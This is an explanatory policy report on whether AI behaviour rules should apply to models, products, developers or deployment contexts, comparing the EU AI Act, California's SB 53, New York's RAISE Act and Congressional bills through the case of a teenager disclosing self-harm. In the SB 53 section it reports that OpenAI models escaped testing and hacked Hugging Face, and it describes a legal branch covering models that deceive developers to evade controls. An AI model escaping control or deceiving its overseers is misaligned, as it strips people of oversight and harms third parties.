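# Whether AI Behaviour Rules Should Apply to Models, Products or Deployment Contexts

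## What are a model, a product and a deployment context?

Several governments now have laws about how artificial intelligence must behave towards people. Such a rule specifies both a behaviour, for instance that a chatbot must tell its users it is a machine, and what the rule applies to. Some laws apply to the trained network inside a service. Others apply to the finished app or to the company that trained the network, and some depend on the user's age or how the user gets access. Because the same network can run in both a bank's help desk and a child's toy, the choice of what a rule applies to often determines whether it has any effect.

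An *alignment requirement* is a rule about how an AI system must or must not behave towards people. (In AI research, "alignment" means getting AI to act as people intend.) Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains one, which the compliance firm Modulos summarises as a duty to tell users that they are interacting with AI. Two more come from a Colorado chatbot act, House Bill 26-1263, which takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Whiteford's guide, *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments* (2026), the act calls for protocols on prompts about self-harm and restricts presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. Duties about paperwork or security are not alignment requirements. For example, a second Colorado act requires developers to supply technical information about systems that influence decisions such as hiring and lending,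 but a company could supply all of it even if its chatbot treated people badly.

### From the training run to the user

The *developer* is the company that trains the model. The *model* is the network that training produces, and its behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and produces more text. The weights do not include a list of users, an age check or a user interface. Under EU law, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (*Recital 97*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) and become systems only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

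Most of the model's behaviour also comes from training. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each publish a long description of how their models should behave and train the models on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates a fairly small set of hard rules, which companies and users cannot override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. Any company that builds on the model inherits both.

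The developer can then release the model in several ways. It can put the model in its own app. It can sell access through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send text to the model and get a reply. It can offer the model through a cloud company, as OpenAI does (the menu beside OpenAI's *Changelog* for programmers lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud). Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal web software, explains that a developer that hosts its model typically keeps the weights private, controls how customers get access and chooses when to update. Once the weights are public, the essay adds, the developer can no longer withdraw every copy, monitor how people use them or ensure its safeguards stay in place.

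The *operator* is the company that offers a chatbot or AI feature to users, whether or not it trained the model. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. An operator that rents a hosted model normally cannot change the model's weights, except through extra training that the developer sells as a service, but it controls nearly everything else. It writes the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which can give the model a name and a personality or confine it to one subject. It can add filters that block certain messages or replies. It also decides which data and tools the model can reach, runs the user accounts and chooses what to log.

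Users interact with a *product*, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and connected tools. Some products add a great deal outside the model's weights. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer, work across the apps the user connects, and undergo a separate check before they act.

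Operators and users may each see only part of what a model receives and produces. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says it may insert its own messages into an operator's traffic, and that the operator may not know about them or receive the model's hidden reasoning. Users typically see their own messages and the replies, and may not know there is a system prompt. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares that version with the October 2026 revision and finds the order of authority among these parties "fundamentally unchanged". AI developers also write system prompts for their own apps. Lawfare, a US legal publication, noted in January 2026 that these prompts can change rapidly, and that Anthropic publishes its prompts while other labs keep theirs private.

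The developer also has limited information about users. Messages to a hosted model pass through its computers, or a cloud partner's, but the operator holds the account records, with the user's name and perhaps her age, and can choose whether to share them. The developer controls the operator largely through a contract. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), operators must agree to the company's usage policies, and by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. The developer can tighten these terms. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since November 12, clarifies what the company requires for high-risk uses in areas like health and finance. According to the constitution, operators often aren't following conversations in real time, so there may well be no person at either company watching when a user types something alarming.

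The same words mean different things in different documents. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds on its API, which is an operator in the sense above. In EU law, the European Commission's *Article 3* uses "operator" more broadly, to cover importers and distributors as well. The Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" are more useful. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds someone else's model into its own system is a "downstream provider".

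That leaves the *deployment context*: who offers the product, to whom, for what purpose and with what consequences. Engineers who work on the safety of machines have long taken context as their starting point. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the robot needs limits on its force and very reliable control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. It is the same robot both times, and somebody who inspected it in the warehouse could not have said which safeguard mattered more. (Whether one can sensibly call a model safe before knowing its use is a matter of dispute.)

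The EU AI Act uses a concept similar to deployment context, "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use. The Act takes that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. People can therefore use a product in ways outside its intended purpose, and the Act calls some of these uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

### Three boundaries

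Lawmakers who want a rule to cover only some uses of AI mostly draw one of three boundaries. They may write the boundary into a definition or add it as an *exemption*, a clause that excludes a product, buyer or use from a law that would otherwise cover it.

The *access channel* is the way a user reaches a model. A rule might cover a chatbot that anyone can open on the web but not the same chatbot when a bank buys it for its staff.

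*Audience* refers to who the users are. A law might allow a chatbot to play an adult's romantic partner but not a child's. The operator would then need some form of *age assurance*, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age.

*Generality* is the range of things the AI can do. A shop's bot that only tracks parcels sits at one end, and an assistant that will discuss anything sits at the other. This boundary is slipperier than it looks, because it can run through the product or through the model. The parcel bot may well be a *general-purpose model*, one able to do many different tasks and to go into many products, with a system prompt that keeps it to parcels. It is then a narrow product on a general model, and a law about general-purpose models and a law about general-purpose chatbots would treat it differently. (Some laws single out *frontier models*, the most capable of the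 general-purpose ones, often by the amount of computation that went into training them.)

A rule can also combine boundaries. For example, a rule for chatbots that are open to the public and that minors use applies only to products that meet both conditions.

### One message, four routes

A single case makes it easier to compare where laws draw these lines. Suppose a 14-year-old tells an AI that she is thinking of harming herself. She could be using the same model through the developer's own chat app, an assistant inside a messaging app, a homework tool that a company has sold to her school, or a talking toy whose maker buys API access. The messaging company and the homework company also rent the model from the developer.

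| Route | Operator | What the operator may know of her age | Who might step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat app | The developer | The age she gave at sign-up, or an estimate from her use | The developer's staff, or a parent with a linked account |
| Assistant in a messaging app | The messaging company | The age on her messaging account | The messaging company's staff |
| Homework tool | An education company, with the school as its customer | Her school year, if the school supplies a class list | A teacher or counsellor, if the tool alerts one |
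| Talking toy | The toy maker | The age range on the box, which is wrong for her | Whoever is in the room |

On the first route, the developer controls every layer and can build a product for her age group. OpenAI has done so with ChatGPT for Teens, but the child safety group Common Sense Media tested the product extensively and found failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered findings about one safeguard, the alert to a parent. The model's weights alone cannot provide this alert, because somebody has to have linked a parent to the account and software outside the model has to send the message.

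Another developer may not let her use its own app. Anthropic requires users of its Claude.ai app to be over 18, but it expects that minors will still use Claude, partly through platforms that other companies design for younger users. So a girl who is too young for Claude.ai could be allowed to use the same model through her homework tool.

The assistant in the messaging app is an *embedded feature*, an AI function inside an app whose main purpose is something else. She opened the app to talk to her friends. She may have had an account for years without the company ever considering her a chatbot user.

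The homework tool has the longest chain because it adds a school between the operator and the girl. The school probably has the best information about her, while the developer may have only the text of the conversation. The system prompt may well tell the model to stick to schoolwork, which would make her message off topic. An operator can also tell the model not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even if the user asks. Anthropic gives this as an example of an instruction Claude should simply follow, though the company also keeps some protections for users that no operator can remove.

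Of the four, the toy has the least built around the model. It has no screen to show a helpline number, and its maker may have written the system prompt for a much younger child. CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* reports that such toys are on sale and use technology similar to that of chatbots like ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes a BBC test in which a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a crisis reply about self-harm. The 14-year-old might have needed such a reply, but it was useless as an answer to the question and unsuitable for three-year-olds. Nobody could find out who makes the plush toy, so there is no one to ask whether the reply came from the model, a system prompt or a filter.

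Much stays the same across the four routes. Her words do, and so do her age and the danger she is in. The weights are identical by assumption, and with them whatever the model learned in training about answering a person in crisis. (In practice an operator might have paid for extra training, or the developer might serve different versions to different customers. Holding the weights fixed means that any steady difference between the four replies must come from what surrounds the model.)

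The developer's own promises can differ between routes. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages companies using its API to do the same but, subject to its usage policies, does not require it. It also allows its own rules to vary with the product and the user's age. On the three outside routes, the model may have little information about its deployment in any case. OpenAI states that a model used through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the company sending the messages. If the toy maker and the homework company both forward the girl's sentence with no system prompt, the model receives the same input from each.

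## What are the arguments for regulating the model, the use or the developer?

The American debate about what AI rules should target has mostly concerned catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. One camp wants to regulate the uses of AI, a second wants to regulate models, and a third wants to regulate the few companies that train the most capable models. Their arguments also bear on alignment requirements, but some are weaker there, because a chatbot can treat a user terribly without causing a catastrophe.

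A law of this kind needs a trigger, the fact that brings someone under the law, and duties for whoever it covers, and these two choices are easy to confuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) distinguish the two in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper. They want facts about a company to trigger the law, but they accept that some of the duties might concern the properties of models. A law could also do the reverse, applying to any company that trains a very large model but requiring only that the company keep its computers secure.

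### Rules for uses

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, includes the example of phishing, in which a thief sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. A thief may ask a model for a persuasive email to a bank's customers in exactly the words an honest marketer would use. The link or attachment makes the email criminal, and the thief can add it afterwards. The model therefore can't avoid helping thieves unless it also refuses honest marketers.

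The general argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on who asked for it, why, and what happens to it next.
2. The model often has no information about these things.
3. No amount of training lets a model act on facts that never reach it.
4. So rules should apply where somebody does have the facts, for instance to the mail provider that can scan the link or the company that offers the product.

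The premises are hard to dispute as long as the word "often" stays in them, but the conclusion is less certain. If the model lacks a fact, it doesn't follow that anybody else has it. A toy maker, for example, knows little more than the model about who is holding the toy. Sometimes the model also has the fact that matters. When the 14-year-old writes that she is thinking of harming herself, that is enough to call for a careful reply, whatever else the model doesn't know about her. A ban on playing a child's romantic partner is different, because one can't tell that the output is wrong without knowing that the user is a child. The argument is therefore a strong one against leaving the romance ban to the model alone, but it has little force against a rule on how models answer people in crisis.

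In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) also favour rules for uses, but for different reasons. For about a decade, regulators designed their tools for task-specific AI, such as a program that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The paper describes four ways in which general-purpose AI does not fit the assumptions behind those tools.

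The most important argument against regulating the model is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Programs for hiring, credit and tenant screening all support decisions about people, so they raise the same worries about fairness and accountability, and one set of rules can cover them all. A general-purpose model can screen tenants too, but it can also write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable material, or draft legal documents, where the worry is invented content and leaked confidential information. Because these worries have only the model in common, a regulator writing one rule for it must leave out the details of each and rely on technical properties such as the model's size or its *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train it. Compute is easy to define and measure, but it is a poor guide to most harms. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad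 in scope "but shallow in substance".

This argument is persuasive about tenant screening and legal drafting, but less so about alignment requirements, because a few of them have the same purpose in nearly all uses. Hardly anyone wants a storyteller, legal drafter or screening assistant to urge a distressed user to hurt herself, or to insist that it is human when she sincerely asks. A rule about either behaviour would not need to leave out much.

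Testing is also harder for general-purpose AI. The maker of a loan program can hold back some past cases with known outcomes, run the program on them and count its mistakes. Such a test has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and another tester can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers use specially written questions to measure broad abilities like reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, the link between those scores and real work is "often quite tenuous". Testing the finished product solves only part of the problem. Testers can check how a parcel-tracking bot handles parcel questions, but those tests don't show how it will reply when a user types something else, such as that they want to die.

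There are two remaining differences. General-purpose AI raises legal questions that rarely came up before, which brings in new experts and interest groups. Many companies also share in building and offering it, which makes responsibility hard to assign. This complicates rules about uses at least as much as rules about models, because a rule about use needs somebody to obey it. For example, nobody could identify the maker of the plush toy that the BBC tested.

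Wang and colleagues also give examples of legislators missing the distinction. New York's A6453-B, the bill behind the state's later frontier law, defined AI as something that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That wording suits loan-approval software, but the bill's clauses on stolen model weights were plainly about generative systems. New Mexico's HB 60 has the opposite fault. It requires disclosure of the sources or owners of the datasets and the factors in the data behind an output. A company could supply this information for loan-approval software but hardly for a general-purpose model.

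Their recommendations are more moderate than the slogan "regulate uses, not models". They would aim rules at use cases and impacts, and use technical proxies such as compute sparingly, after weighing the alternatives. Regulators would also look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including the parts that involve no AI, such as the mail filter and the bank's checks on unusual transfers in a phishing case.

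*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds a practical reason to regulate use. Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule about a model comes too late for the copies people have already downloaded, and the law can then reach only those who use them. But the same fact can support rules that apply before release, because that is the last chance to change what every copy contains, and a rule about uses doesn't apply yet. Which conclusion is right depends on whether anything the developer does before release will last. People who download weights can train them further, and can often train refusals away, so a duty to make the model refuse certain requests might not be effective for long, although a decision to keep the weights private would be.

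Rules for uses may be more burdensome than their supporters hope. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that they can cost as much as rules for models, and often much more, citing the EU AI Act and the US state bills that followed it. The cost falls first on the companies that adopt AI. If it deters them, developers lose customers and benefit less from the freedom to experiment that was supposed to be this approach's advantage.

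### Rules for models

The case for regulating models requires only that safety is sometimes a property of the model. Some safeguards would then belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, but it is hard to decide which belong where.

The case for regulating the model is clearest for the few capabilities that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as giving expert help with a chemical weapon. Training puts these capabilities in the model's weights, so they are present in every product that uses the model, including the talking toy and the developer's own app. Each operator could try to filter them out, but a determined user needs only one operator who does it badly. The developer can deal with the problem once, before anybody has access, so supporters conclude that rules about such capabilities should apply to the model. The phishing example doesn't weaken this argument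 much, because nerve agents, unlike persuasive emails, have very few honest uses. The model may still lack the facts to tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, since the two may ask similar questions, but when the possible harm is this large it may be reasonable to turn some honest researchers away or make them prove who they are.

Some dangers also arise before anyone uses a model in the ordinary sense. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. The case did not begin with an operator offering the models to a customer, so a law about uses would have applied only if it counted the developer's own tests as a use.

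Supporters of model rules also argue that binding only the companies downstream lets developers outsource safety, and this argument matters more for everyday behaviour. If the law punishes operators when a chatbot handles a suicidal user badly but places no duty on the developer, the developer can sell a poorly behaved model and leave thousands of operators to fix it with system prompts and filters. Most operators can't retrain the model, and many don't know what to test for. They would repeat one another's work, and the smallest, like the toy maker, would do it worst.

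How much this happens depends on the operators' bargaining power. A large messaging company can demand a better model or go to a competitor, so a duty on the messaging company puts some pressure on the developer. A toy maker with a few thousand customers has to accept the model as it is. Courts may also hold the maker of a model liable for harm further down the chain, which would change the developer's incentives. Conversely, if the law binds only developers, an operator can point to the developer's compliance and release an untested product built on a model that passed its tests.

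The main argument for applying alignment requirements to the model is that they take effect wherever the model is used. If the model responded better to people in crisis, the girl would get a better reply on all four of her routes. But the same behaviour would also appear where nobody wants it. For example, a charity that trains crisis-line volunteers might want a model to play a caller in despair, and a rule that forced every model to drop the role and recite a helpline number would spoil the exercise. A rule for models therefore works best for behaviour that hardly any legitimate operator would want to change, or for defaults that operators can change for a good reason.

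A law about models must also say which models it covers, and this is the weakest part of the case for regulating models. American bills have mostly set the threshold by training compute, at 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research shows that models above this threshold are especially likely to be dangerous. The threshold's supporters meant it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

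Problems with using a training-compute threshold appeared almost at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this kind also do better on many tasks when they get more time to think, so the same weights can be more or less capable depending on how much computing power goes into each answer. Training compute doesn't measure that, or the effect of the other software and models that developers now combine into one system.

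How to count the computation used to train a model is also open to argument. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the usual view was that about 99 percent of it went into *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results), took the rest. By 2025 industry observers put the share of these later stages at 10 to 20 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation that another model used to write practice material, and whether repeated work counts twice if a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. They also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators can answer all of these questions, but two states may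 answer them differently, and a developer has a reason to prefer whichever answer exempts its model.

A law could refer directly to dangerous properties instead of using a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is premature while researchers still disagree about how to measure such properties and which of them matter. They also think the main value of frontier regulation is finding out about dangers early. A law that takes effect only after someone has demonstrated a dangerous property would miss that opportunity.

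### Rules for developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should apply to companies based on the size of their AI work, measured for example by total annual spending on AI research or on compute. They argue that training frontier models costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so only about five to ten firms in the United States do it, and a regulator can identify them without knowing anything about their latest models. They add that American regulators have long supervised firms as a whole in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

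Supporters of regulating the developer also argue that much of the risk never appears in any one model. For instance, a developer may let a rival steal its research secrets or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. A law that regulates the company can cover these failures as well as how the company tests its models, and it does not go out of date when training methods change. It also applies while a model is still in training, when dangerous properties are likely to appear and are hardest to measure.

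Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the new and severe risks of the most advanced AI, and do not claim that it should replace every rule about models or uses. They leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that harmful uses may need their own laws.

Outside those limits, the spending trigger picks out the wrong companies. Research spending is probably some guide to whether a firm can build a system that hacks banks, but it is a very poor guide to how intimate the firm's product becomes with its users. A start-up with twenty employees can download published weights, write a system prompt for a devoted girlfriend and release it to teenagers within weeks. No spending threshold designed for five to ten very large companies would cover that start-up. On each of the girl's four routes, such a law would apply to the developer. It would miss the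 homework company and the toy maker, and it would cover the messaging company only if that company also did a great deal of AI research.

A company-level trigger could still help somewhat with all four if the duties it triggered covered how the developer trains its models to treat people. American frontier AI laws have not used it for that purpose.

### What California rejected and what it enacted

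California first tried to regulate models. Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment limited it to models whose compute cost at least $100 million. Critics had pointed out that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed number of operations would eventually cover ordinary models. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain kinds of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages from developers that failed to comply.

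Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even for trivial tasks. This objection is close to the argument for regulating uses. He ended by refusing to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a passage quoted in an analysis for the California Assembly.

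Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report came out in June 2025, and in September he signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act does not specifically cover small models or high-risk settings, although his reasons for the veto suggested it might. Another California Assembly analysis records that legislators removed models below the compute threshold before the bill passed. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and instead required the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. The threshold is still 10^26, and the biggest change from the vetoed bill is that the duties are lighter. The act imposes no general duty of reasonable care and mostly requires developers to write down what they do about catastrophic risk, publish it and keep to it. GovAI's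 *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims.

California's SB 53 bases its duties on both the model and the company. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

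| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Frontier models; reports on other models are voluntary |
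| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Frontier models |

"Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

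The Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow SB 53 is. The law did not cover it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener calls that a mistake. The reason seems to be the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four branches. Three require death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs another company a few million dollars can easily meet none of them. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)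 announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

The law could miss a break-in by an AI model, and it would do even less for the girl. Her case involves one person, no weapon and none of the listed crimes. A model that gives a terrible answer in an ordinary chat has not escaped anyone's control in the usual sense. If a chatbot encouraged her and she hurt herself, someone might still argue that this was a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", a phrase the act does not define. The parts of the act most relevant to ordinary users are three items in the transparency report: the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way for the public to contact the developer. A company could honestly report that it intends its model as a companion for people of any age, and these duties would not forbid that use.

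The act does cover all four routes in one respect, because it defines deploying a model as letting outsiders use it, change it, copy it or build it into their own software. A developer therefore deploys a model whether it sells an app, rents out an API or publishes the weights. But the duties stay with the developer on every route. The homework company would not become a frontier developer by giving the model some extra training, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

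### Which models are above 10^26?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says outsiders had typically guessed too high. The disclosure suggests that SB 53 does not apply to Anthropic's main products, though that depends on the statute's wording.

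Kaplan's figure can show whether Claude models are covered only if it counts the same operations as California's act. The act adds up the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes the later stages. It also quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models "used considerably less". On that basis, most of the 2026 Claude models are probably not "frontier models" in California.

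The act leaves several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions open. It has no express rule about computation that another model uses to produce training data, or about failed training runs. It does seem to count successive modifications cumulatively. If a developer starts with a base model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and modifies it twice, using 1.5 × 10^25 each time, the second version's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the developer instead makes two separate products from the same base, each totals 9.5 × 10^25 and falls below it. Two very similar models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of the order in which the developer built them.

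Anthropic as a company is very likely still covered. Its statement is about "most" of its releases, and as Vladimir Nesov remarks in the same LessWrong thread, the largest ones may have exceeded the threshold. One model above the threshold, or one unfinished run that Anthropic intends to take above it, would make the company a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million.

But a covered developer's duties are limited, because each one in the table refers back to frontier models. The framework must apply to a developer's frontier models, and the transparency report is due when it releases one. Even the ban on false statements depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which involves a frontier model. If a developer discovers that one of its models below the frontier threshold has caused a critical safety incident, it is "encouraged, but not required" to report it. A company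 can therefore be a large frontier developer while none of the act's main duties apply to the model most of its customers use. If all its models stayed below the threshold, it would owe nothing under the act, however rich it was. Developers may choose to publish the same information for all their models, but then the public depends on their goodwill, which the act was meant to improve on.

This is good evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about compute, and some evidence for their remedy. A law triggered by a company's total spending and covering everything it builds would include the smaller Claude models. But it would not solve the problem permanently. If better methods let Anthropic build leading models with less compute, the same methods will in time let much smaller firms build comparable ones, and those firms may fall below any threshold of spending or revenue. California's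 legislators acknowledged this in the findings at the start of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The act also requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can know before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The current threshold is hard for outsiders to verify, since public estimates of Anthropic's compute were mostly wrong until the company corrected them. The legislature would have to make any change.

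Finding a replacement among the properties of models is hard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss is unsuitable for alignment requirements because it does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the stage in which, according to Kaplan, models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. A kind model and a cruel one could therefore start from the same pretrained network and have the same loss.

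### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have followed California closely in enacting frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts that law's "foreseeable and material risk" with the narrower test in the RAISE Act as a bill, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above 10^26 operations to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.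 A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees them. The department is used to supervising whole companies, which is the tradition Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to borrow from. But like SB 53, the act addresses severe harm on a large scale, and it has no rule about how a chatbot should talk to a child.

Three bills in Congress would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

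The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. It has changed a good deal since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first version in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. That version increased duties with the size of the developer and replaced a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scaling duties by size is again the company-level approach. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges much weaker than FRONTIER.

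Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the purest example of a rule for models. It would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are deployed, including internally. This makes it the best suited of the three bills to incidents that happen before there is a product. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to build models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. These rules would govern how a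 developer conducts research and could apply before any particular model exists. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

None of the measures that Hashim and colleagues describe concerns how a chatbot should treat an ordinary user. The approval in MONITOR or the safety standards in SAFE could in principle cover this, since an evaluator who tests a model for hacking could also test how it answers a suicidal teenager. But the evaluator would still be testing the model, or at most the developer's own version of it. Even if its answers were good, the evaluator would learn nothing about the toy maker's system prompt, which might not be written until a year later.

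## How does EU law divide duties among models, systems and uses?

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers both dangerous models and ordinary chatbots, whereas California's frontier law binds developers and concerns catastrophes. The Act has four layers. It bans some practices, puts heavy duties on systems meant for certain high-risk uses, requires disclosure from systems that talk to people or generate content, and separately regulates general-purpose models. One chatbot can fall under several layers, and a different company may owe the duties in each. South Korea's law has a similar split to the AI Act's. Compensation for injuries comes under a different EU law, the Product Liability Directive.

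### Practices banned for any system

Article 5 bans certain practices whatever the system is for. Subject to various conditions, companies may not score people on their social behaviour, scrape photographs in bulk to build face-recognition databases, or infer the emotions of staff and pupils. Two other bans, more relevant to chatbots, cover manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Each applies only if the practice materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Nobody could establish that by inspecting a model's weights, so *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a case-by-case assessment.

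In July 2026 EU legislators added two bans through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus. One concerns "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both are alignment requirements because they concern what a system produces.

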